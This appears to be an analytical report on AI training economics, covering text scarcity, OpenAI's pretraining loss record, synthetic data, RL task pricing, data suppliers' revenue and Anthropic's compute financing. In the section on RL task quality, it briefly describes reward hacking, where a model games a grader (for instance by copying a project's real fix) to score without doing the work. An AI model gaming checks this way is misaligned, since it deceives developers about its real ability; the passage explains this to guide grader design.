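Outsiders can't check the forecast directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing theirs. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, four passes over 30 trillion tokens are equivalent to one pass over about 110 trillion, which is below the forecast's 300 trillion but already above the low end of its interval.

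Some leading researchers have said that developers have exhausted the good human text, a state that Stanford HAI calls "peak data". That could mean either that no more has been written or that more exists but developers can't get it. The second problem has become more common. Publishers can tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, or can put their pages behind a login. Stanford HAI reports that the volume of openly available training data is declining, though it gives no figure, and that companies are turning to private sources. In May 2025, for example, Amazon signed a license to train on the *New York Times*.

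Blocking mostly affects text that a developer doesn't yet have. A company that copied a site before the site blocked it still has the old pages, while a newcomer may have to pay for them or do without. So blocking probably hurts new developers more than established ones, at least until the old pages go out of date.

Humans also write a smaller share of new web pages than they used to. Stanford HAI cites research by the company Graphite suggesting that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. The web can therefore keep growing quickly without a similar increase in human-written text.

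### OpenAI's loss record

If a lack of text were stopping progress in pretraining, the loss of new models should level off. Developers kept their loss figures private until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released a series going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought it more urgent to give the industry a shared measure for building safety standards.

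The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. OpenAI calculated it for 13 base models (models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages) on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Those losses mean the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

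Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the series for METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

$$L(t) = L_0 - s_1 t - (s_2 - s_1)\max(0,\; t - \tau)$$

Here $t$ is the release date in years, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the yearly falls in loss before and after the break, and $\tau$ is the date of the break. In the best fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

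The formula has four adjustable numbers and at most 13 points to fit them to, so the sevenfold figure is rough. METR now puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Even a fourfold speed-up is large, and the Chinchilla formula predicts a slowdown from steady growth in compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and text keeps pace, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by about 22% a year, so the absolute fall should get smaller every year. If the amount of text is fixed, the fall should slow even more. Something other than steadily growing compute must therefore have changed at OpenAI.

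One possibility is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and plenty of spare chips in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from that month, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers this the default explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

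The individual models fit this account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which did about as well as GPT-5.5. So extra compute could still lower the loss during the flat years, but OpenAI moved its effort to later stages of training. A shortage of text is therefore an unlikely explanation for the flat years. The fast improvement of 2026 also may not last once OpenAI has caught up.

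Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies' loss levels can't be compared because they used different test text.

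### What the loss record can't settle

OpenAI's series measures loss on code, so it would have fallen the same way if the company had run out of new prose and made up for it with code. Models can write unlimited amounts of code, and a developer can run each program to see whether it works. Training on more code also lowers a model's loss on code, even if the model learns nothing more about medicine or history. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the choice of how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that may still bring gains.

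A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the series. OpenAI switched tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by 11% even if the model were no worse. This would hide some progress around 2024 and make the later speed-up look bigger. But it couldn't produce the steep fall within 2026 unless OpenAI had switched again.

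OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as possible but doubtful. Raschka wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would help a lot, because a model that reaches a lower loss with the same compute must have been trained with better data or methods, whereas one that needed ten times the compute may not have been.

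It is also unclear how much pretraining matters to the finished product. OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026, but two indexes that combine many tests of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, do not. In a research note that Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance when they reason at length before answering. Test scores could then keep rising while the loss stood still, as they did before 2026. This is only a hypothesis, but Kaplan makes a related point about training. By Techkoll's account of his article, large-scale RL brought Anthropic big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

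In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without better pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose over time 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture. He is unsure whether closed models behave similarly, but if they do, a text shortage that stopped all progress in pretraining would slow overall progress by about half. RL has its own data problem because it needs good tasks, but a shortage of human-written text doesn't limit it in the same way.

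### Better text or more text?

A developer can also improve a model by using better text instead of more of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data with those from better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public dataset released that year. They trained models using different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with a 2025 dataset, at several levels of compute up to 10¹⁹ operations.

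Loss is not useful for comparing models trained on different datasets, because each model would have an advantage on text like its training data. So Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and converted the differences into compute. An efficiency gain of 12 means a model reaches a given score with a twelfth of the compute. At 10¹⁹ operations, they found a gain of 12.0 times from the datasets and 3.7 times from the recipes. Multiplied together, these gains make training 44 times as efficient over six years, or nearly twice as efficient every year. On a logarithmic scale, the data accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

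Test scores are noisier than loss, so the researchers repeated runs with different random starting points. The gains from better recipes and better datasets were mostly independent. Adding up a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer could get most of the benefit of a new dataset without changing its model.

This is evidence about the quality of data rather than the amount, because none of these models was short of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations needs fewer than 6 billion tokens. Even the smallest dataset, a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, had about 9 billion. The later datasets gave better results mainly because their makers had much more web text to choose from and chose better, in some cases by training a classifier to predict which pages would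 improve a model.

Frontier developers can't be nearly as selective. A developer who needs 6 billion tokens can use the best 0.006% of 100 trillion tokens of web text, but one who needs 60 trillion has to use more than half of it or train on a smaller selection many times. Patel and Han say that frontier developers use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio, which leaves even less room to filter. They also suspect that large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm, and they cite work in which dozens of passes over a small selection did worse than fewer passes over a larger, lower-quality one. Min cites experiments by Fang and colleagues that had the opposite result, so the point at which filtering starts to hurt probably depends on the training recipe.

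GPT-4.5's pretraining took about 20 million times as many operations as the largest run in the experiment. That estimate, about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, assumes 70,000 H100 chips ran for 125 days at a quarter of their peak speed. Small runs may also understate the gains from improvements in model design, many of which were never meant to save compute at small scale. They keep training stable when a developer uses far more parameters and chips, which isn't a problem in a run of 10¹⁹ operations. The 12.0 and 3.7 are therefore poor guides to what frontier developers gain from each kind of improvement. It still seems safe to conclude that better selection helped a great deal in the past, and that it becomes less useful when the text left to select from runs short.

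Stanford HAI goes further in its case for data quality, crediting careful data selection and the removal of duplicates for the results of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It calls the model comparable on several tests to Grok 4, which is about 90 times larger. But in its own chart of results on a high-school mathematics competition, an Olmo 3 model scores 78.1% and Grok 4 scores 92.7%, so the smaller model made three times as many mistakes. Both are also reasoning models, and their scores depend heavily on training after pretraining.

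### Can models write the missing text?

The usual objection to synthetic text is that models trained on it get worse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, and a developer trains its next model only on a thousand new documents written by its current one. Even if the current model mentions the fact at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the new documents contain it, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. The next model then cannot learn the fact, and neither can any model trained on its output. Over several rounds, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear, and each model's mistakes pass to the next.

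That argument depends on the developer throwing away the human text. If the developer adds synthetic documents but keeps the originals, the model can still learn the rare fact. Experiments Stanford HAI has followed over three years show that performance can collapse when synthetic data replaces real data, and that mixing in real data can prevent this. In some of those experiments, though, adding synthetic data neither hurt nor helped.

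In more recent work, mixing synthetic and real data made training five to ten times as fast in some cases, but the finished models were no better than models trained on real data. That saves compute, but a developer that has run out of text needs a way to use more compute to get a better model. Kim and colleagues achieved this in small models by training them on rewritten web pages, though the model that rewrote the pages had been trained on far more text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or were built for a narrow task. Stanford HAI concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a lack of human text in pretraining. But leading developers publish so little about their training data that the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to what they have achieved in private.

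Synthetic data works best where something other than the model can check it, as in programming, where code can be tested, and mathematics, where proofs can be verified. When a developer keeps only the attempts that pass, the check adds information the model lacked, because the model alone could not reliably tell its good attempts from its bad ones. No comparable check exists for a history essay. A developer can ask another model to grade it, but that model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas like mathematics and coding. By 2026, Stanford HAI found growing evidence that it helps in the stages after pretraining, including RL.

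### How far can money buy better data?

Filtering takes little compute. A filter with one billion parameters uses about two billion operations to read a token, so running it over 100 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10²³ operations. At a quarter of an H100's peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $440,000, a thousandth of the cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining. Generating 100 trillion tokens with a trillion-parameter model would cost at least $440 million, since writing a token takes a thousand times as many operations as filtering one and usually uses the chips less efficiently. A model with 10 billion parameters could generate them for about $4.4 million, though its text might not be good enough to train a much larger model.

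The harder part of filtering is finding out which text helps. A developer has to train a model on each candidate selection and compare the results. On the same assumptions, one run of the size Patel and Han used costs about $22, so a university group can afford a thousand of them. But a selection that works for a small model may not suit a large one. At 10²³ operations, still a two-thousandth of GPT-4.5's pretraining, each run costs about $220,000, and a thousand of them cost $220 million. Developers that can't afford this have to guess which text works at that scale. Developers also need researchers who know what is worth testing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested to Patel that much of this work is repetitive enough that AI may come to do it.

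The datasets behind the twelvefold gain are public, so a developer with little money can download the best of them for free. Data selection gives a large developer an advantage over rivals only to the extent that its private datasets are better than the public ones, and nobody has published a measurement of that difference.

Exclusive text is a more obvious source of advantage, and developers with money can license some of it. Private messages and other unpublished writing are much harder to get. Villalobos and colleagues left this text out of their estimate because of legal obstacles and because it is scattered across platforms whose owners have competing interests. Owners that develop AI themselves, such as Google and Meta, have good reason not to sell it to rivals.

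## What does training data cost compared with compute?

Developers copied most of their pretraining text from the web and paid little or nothing for it. But reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks with reliable graders, and the web has no comparable supply of those. Developers now pay other companies to do much of the work of building them.

The gains from RL explain why AI developers are willing to pay. In December 2026 Kaplan compared OpenAI's models by pretraining loss and by an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from RL, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A Japanese summary of the same figures, *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), puts the two losses at 0.904 and 0.902. It also lists GPT-4.5, which had a much lower loss of 0.876 after a far larger pretraining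 run but scored only 137.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement in its main models came from later training. OpenAI increased both its RL compute and its supply of tasks during that time, so comparing these models can't show how much each contributed.

### What makes an RL task useful

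For Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people who build or buy RL tasks. An RL task has a prompt that sets out the problem, a grader, and usually an environment, meaning the software and files the model can act on. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of Excel, the prompt asks for a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a correct one. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

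A task teaches the model nothing if every attempt gets the same score. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training gives attempt $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with a positive weight and less likely to repeat those with a negative one. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from and the developer has wasted the compute.

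When a model passes a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts includes both a pass and a failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

A model that passes a task 2% of the time has a 73% chance of passing it at least once in 64 attempts, but the chance is only 6% if it passes 0.1% of the time. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. A developer might also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As models improve, the developer therefore has to buy harder tasks, although it can often keep the environment.

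A bad grader can do more harm than an impossible task. If the model can get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, training teaches it to cheat. In a programming task, the model might look through the project's later history and copy the real fix. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one said achieving it took many rounds of checking. A researcher also complained that many suppliers use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites that are useless as training environments.

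### How much should a developer pay for a task?

The best-known argument for expensive tasks is *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written by three founders of Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks. They estimated how much a developer spends on compute for each task. They expected an attempt to take about 500,000 tokens within a year, five times the length they were seeing then. At $15 per million tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4 output, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used to train R1, costs $480. If the developer uses the task five times across experiments and final runs, the total is $2,400.

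They concluded that a developer would be foolish to spend only $100 on a task that would use $2,400 of compute. Tasks and compute are complements, so spending too little on one wastes some of the other. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

The $15 is a selling price, so it has to cover more than the compute needed to produce the tokens. Erdil and his co-founders defend using it as an opportunity cost, because xAI could have sold that compute to customers instead. That reasoning holds if customers are waiting to buy at the full price, as many were during the compute shortage of 2026. The figure is too high if xAI would have had to cut its price to sell more, or if the chips would have stood idle. If the real cost is a third of the price, one run costs $160 and five cost $800. Their calculation also leaves out the compute for adjusting the model after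 each group of attempts, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

Even a correct compute cost doesn't tell a developer what to pay for a task. Let $k$ be the compute cost per task and $c$ the price of the task, and suppose that a task's usefulness grows in proportion to $c^{\epsilon}$, with $\epsilon$ between zero and one. A developer with a fixed budget can buy a number of tasks proportional to $1/(c+k)$, so it wants to maximize

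$$\frac{c^{\epsilon}}{c+k}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c^* = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\,k$$

If compute per task doubles, the best price doubles too, which supports the founders' prediction that the two would rise together. How high that price is also depends on $\epsilon$.

| Gain in usefulness from a 10% higher price | $\epsilon$ | Best price if compute costs $2,400 | Best price if compute costs $800 |
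| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1% | 0.1 | $267 | $89 |
| About 2% | 0.2 | $600 | $200 |
| About 5% | 0.5 | $2,400 | $800 |

This simple model assumes that the usefulness of tasks adds up, so it overstates the value of cheap tasks if many of them are near copies. Still, it shows that paying $100 for a task can make sense if a more expensive one wouldn't be much better. The founders' conclusion depends on how usefulness rises with price, but they give no measurement of this.

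Cheap training tasks can work well in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It keeps a change only if at least one of the project's tests fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and nothing that worked before breaks. About 21,000 tasks remain, fewer than 5% of the original changes, but software checks them and no expert has to write anything. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Another process, SWE-smith, has a model insert bugs into working programs and keeps the bugs that make a test fail.

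A developer can also try a cheap task before committing much compute to it. Eight attempts instead of 64 would cost $60 on Mechanize's figures and would quickly show if the model always passes the task. But eight attempts would be less useful for distinguishing a very hard task from an impossible one, and a high score might still come from cheating. A developer has more reason to pay an expert for tasks that have no test suite, such as a legal brief or a medical judgment.

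The prices that Barber and Denain heard are mostly lower than Mechanize predicted. Interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though an especially complex programming task can, in rare cases, cost $20,000. If compute costs $800 per task, the best price is between $200 and $2,000 for any $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.7. The interviews took place about halfway through the year the prediction covered, so prices may have risen since.

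Environments cost extra. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Spread over 200 tasks, that adds $100 or $1,500 per task. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At the usual price of about $20,000, these would cost several million dollars in total, which is very little compared with its compute bill.

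Two founders of companies that build environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller would charge roughly that much if it otherwise expected to sell the same work to four or five developers. The buyer pays the difference to keep the tasks from its competitors, at least until they commission something similar.

Spending more money doesn't easily improve quality. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard, but managing them and doing quality control is hard." Contractors may have a chatbot do the work, and supervisors have to catch this. Another founder said revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard. A developer facing this shortage can raise its budget and still wait months for good tasks, because it needs additional competent supervisors as well as more contractors.

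### How much do developers spend on data altogether?

No developer publishes a full account of its data spending, but suppliers' revenue gives a rough idea. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade tasks, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information and reported in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91% of the money came from companies that develop general-purpose models. Handshake, originally a job site for students, took little more than a year to build an AI training business with about $1 billion in yearly revenue, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026). Ooak, a newer supplier that licenses company records and builds simulated workplaces, says its annualized revenue exceeds $100 million, according to Shao's *Startup Ooak says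 it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (2026).

| Supplier | Annual rate of revenue | Date | Share paid to contractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | $2 billion | June 2026 | About two thirds |
| Handshake (AI business) | About $1 billion | August 2026 | 60% to 70% |
| Surge | Nearly $1 billion | January 2026 | Not public |
| Ooak | Over $100 million | December 2026 | Not public |

That totals about $4.1 billion a year. The sum combines figures from different dates and includes some sales to other kinds of customers. It leaves out Scale AI, dozens of small companies that build environments, and the developers' own data teams, so the true total is probably higher.

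A developer's data cost is the full amount it pays the supplier, but the supplier keeps much less than that. Handshake has about $300 million left after paying its experts, and Mercor's gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractors received two thirds of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, they earned about $410 million. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that more than five million experts in its network get paid to train models. Split equally among them, $410 million would be about $80 each for six months, so most of them must do very little paid work.

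Mercor expects to raise its margin to 46% next year and 56% by 2030, but its customers are trying to pay less. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies partly to make them compete on price, and that OpenAI is building its own data team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Foody says Mercor already spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries, so some of the money developers pay for human expertise goes back to companies that sell AI.

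Suppliers can also lose a large customer quickly. After Meta took over most of Scale AI, several other developers largely stopped buying from it, because Meta could have learned which data they wanted most. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. A few months later, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds environments, which gives it something to sell besides experts' time (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

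### Does data cost more than compute?

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, and Yuxuan Zhu argue that human data probably costs more than compute for training frontier models. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the combined 2024 revenue of the main data-labeling companies with the compute cost of training six leading models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The revenue was 3.1 times the compute cost. Barber and Denain, by contrast, conclude that compute spending will still far exceed spending on RL environments. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of R&D compute for 2026.

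The two pairs disagree less than it seems, because Zhu and Kang count only the compute in the final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If data costs 3.1 times as much as the final runs, and the final runs are a fraction $f$ of all R&D compute, then

$$\frac{\text{data}}{\text{R\&D compute}} = 3.1 f$$

If final training runs take 9.6% of R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI, data costs 30% as much as R&D compute. If they take 22.6%, as at MiniMax, the highest share Denain and Wu found, data costs 70% as much. Data would cost more than R&D compute only if final runs took more than 32% of R&D compute spending.

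Within Anthropic alone, the comparison also depends on which compute is counted. The company spent more than $5.9 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026, or about $12 billion at an annual rate. The $1 billion it discussed spending on RL environments is about a twelfth of that. But if Anthropic spends the same share of its R&D compute on final training runs as OpenAI does, those runs cost about $1.1 billion a year, only slightly more than the environments.

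For most questions about a frontier developer's budget, it is better to compare data costs with the cost of all R&D compute than with the cost of final training runs alone. Developers need experiments to decide what to put in the final run, and they use purchased data in those experiments too. Zhu and Kang compare data suppliers' total revenue with the cost of compute for only six finished models, which makes data look more expensive than a like-for-like comparison would. Developers can also reuse many of the tasks they bought for one model when they train the next, but they have to pay for chip time again.

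Zhu and Kang's denominator makes more sense for a company that copies a known recipe and needs few experiments. MiniMax spent about $500,000 on compute for the RL training of its M1 model, using 140,000 samples. Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per sample, at which the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a small model for database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 examples, which they price at $60,000. Both data costs are estimates of what people would have charged to write the data. MiniMax may have collected or generated much of its data for far less.

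Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because of Mercor's rapid rise. Mercor's annual revenue had grown from $1 million to $100 million, but Scale AI alone took in $870 million in 2024, so Mercor's growth could not have multiplied the companies' total revenue by anything close to 88. Zhu and Kang may have averaged the companies' growth rates instead. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue at over $1.4 billion.

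The 2026 figures support Barber and Denain. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course to spend about $31 billion on R&D compute in a year. Even if the suppliers' true revenue were $8 billion, twice the sum in the table, and these two developers had paid all of it, they would have spent only about a quarter as much on data as on compute. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute at roughly $800 billion, and no known data contract is close to that size.

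Zhu and Kang could still be right that a shortage of good data will hold back progress, since an input can limit progress even if it takes up a small share of the budget. The interviews suggest that well-checked tasks are scarce, at least in some subjects. Someone would have to measure how much models improve when a frontier developer adds tasks to what it already has, and how much they improve when it adds compute, to show that this scarcity limits developers more than a lack of compute does.

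### What would the free text have cost?

All these comparisons leave out the work of writing the pretraining text. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They summarize the cost as 10 to 1,000 times that of training the models, and put the ratio at about 300 for GPT-4. The ratio for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train, is about 6,000, well outside that range.

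The estimate is deliberately low. It is based on writers producing 30 words a minute, about the speed of slow typing with no pauses for thought, and earning $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel. At this rate the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing.

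At this rate, the 15 trillion tokens (roughly 11 trillion words) in the earlier example of a frontier model would cost about $24 billion. The choice of compute figure to compare this with matters as much here as in the dispute over RL data. The $24 billion is 57 times the estimated $420 million cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining, but it is also what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a little over seven months at its pace in the third quarter of 2026.

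The cost of writing something again is also a poor guide to what a developer would have to pay for it. People had already written the text for their own reasons, and a copy costs almost nothing. A single blog post makes no noticeable difference to a model, so its author would have little bargaining power. A developer facing high prices would buy less text and choose it more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel also count the full cost of the text against one model, although a developer could use the same text for many. None of this settles what authors deserve, which is what Kandpal and Raffel set out to answer. They argue on moral grounds that authors should be compensated, and their estimate shows how much human work developers have used without paying for it.

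Publishers with large collections have negotiated payment. According to news reports from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years, Google's with the forum Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon's with the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Together, the deals come to roughly $130 million a year, about half a percent of the $24 billion. Some also cover showing the publisher's material to users, so the price of the training rights alone is lower.

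In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. For a 70,000-word book, that is over four cents a word, 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate. At that price, all 15 trillion tokens would cost a developer about $480 billion.

But the settlement doesn't set a price for training. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic paid to avoid a trial over the piracy, where damages could have reached $150,000 per book. If other courts agree with that ruling, a developer could get the same text by buying and scanning one copy of each book, for a small fraction of $3,000 per book. The $1.5 billion settlement was more than a third of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, but it equaled only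 about two weeks of the company's compute and infrastructure spending by the third quarter of 2026.

A general duty to pay authors would burden smaller developers most. Kandpal and Raffel estimated that, even at a wage of $3.85 an hour, training text would have cost eight of ten organizations more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of those eight more than all of it. Smaller developers could instead use text that is out of copyright or that its authors have released for anyone to use. Researchers have assembled collections of such text with up to trillions of words, but their mix of subjects and styles differs considerably from that of ordinary web text.

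## Can money buy as much compute as a developer wants?

A developer can run short of compute because it can't raise the money, or because it has the money but can't find enough chips, power and buildings to buy. People call both a shortage of capital. Lenders can end a shortage of money in a few months, but a shortage of equipment lasts until somebody builds more factories and power plants.

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer raising the money. In November 2025, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, it announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Hutcheson traced nearly that much debt behind the plan, none of which Anthropic itself borrowed: $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers.

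### Borrowing for the chips

The chips are TPUs, AI processors that Google designs with the help of Broadcom, a chip company. Funds run by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, and another investment firm, Blackstone, and several banks joined them. The money pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, and the deal works like this:

1. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the $34.5 billion. According to 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, an Apollo business called Atlas SP put in another $0.8 billion as equity and so owns the vehicle.
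2. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs as they become available. Lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years. Its payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the racks.
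5. If the sale brings in too little, Broadcom makes up the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

The debt comes in three tranches, or slices, each with its own interest rate and place in the queue for repayment.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue | Broadcom's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Ahead of B | Yes |
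| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Banks bought the A1 debt. Insurers and other institutions bought A2, including Athene, Apollo's own insurance company.

If Anthropic's lease payments repaid all the debt in five equal yearly installments, at an average interest rate of about 6%, it would owe roughly $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all of its annualized revenue when it announced the plan, but only about 17% of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026.

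### Borrowing for the buildings

The TPUs will go into five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which Anthropic uses through Fluidstack, a cloud company. At each site, a separate project company borrows money, builds the data center and rents it to Fluidstack, which charges Anthropic. The debt averages $10.6 million per megawatt, compared with up to $34.5 million per megawatt for the chips.

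TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings at the Lake Mariner site, and Fluidstack has signed a ten-year lease. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt. In return, Google got the right to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's support begins only when the lease does, so it doesn't protect lenders if the buildings are finished late. That may be one reason the $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt.

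Working with several companies at once also saved time. They already had some of what a new site needs, such as large power connections and permits, and they could build in parallel.

### How much do lenders trust Anthropic?

The A2 lenders accept 5.75%, while the B lenders want 8.5%. The A2 lenders have Broadcom's guarantee and are repaid before the B lenders, so the gap reflects more than how risky lenders consider Anthropic. Without the guarantee, the A2 lenders would still be repaid first and would presumably accept less than 8.5%. Hutcheson therefore treats the 2.75-point gap as the most the guarantee could be worth to them. On $24 billion, that is at most $660 million a year in interest.

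The 5.75% mostly reflects trust in Broadcom, a point that 李, in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, also makes. The 8.5% is more informative about Anthropic. Suppose the B lenders wanted only the same average return as the A2 lenders. Let $q$ be the chance of a default in a given year and $\ell$ the share of their money that they would lose in one. Then

$$1.085\,(1 - q\ell) = 1.0575$$

which makes $q\ell$ about 2.5%. If a default would cost the B lenders everything, they would be allowing for a 2.5% chance of one each year, or 12% over five years. If it would cost them half, they would be allowing for about 23% over five years. The chances they actually had in mind are probably lower, since lenders usually want extra pay for taking a risk at all. The price of the B debt is also uncertain. 董, relaying Bloomberg, reports that it sold at face value, while 李, relaying the *Financial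 Times*, puts it at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which would raise the lenders' return to around 9%.

The B lenders were also relying on the resale value of the TPU racks, which could repay some of their money after a default. They supplied only 13% of the total, and all the rest came with a guarantee, so nobody knows what interest Anthropic would have had to pay for another $30 billion on its own credit, or whether lenders would have supplied it.

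### What if revenue disappoints?

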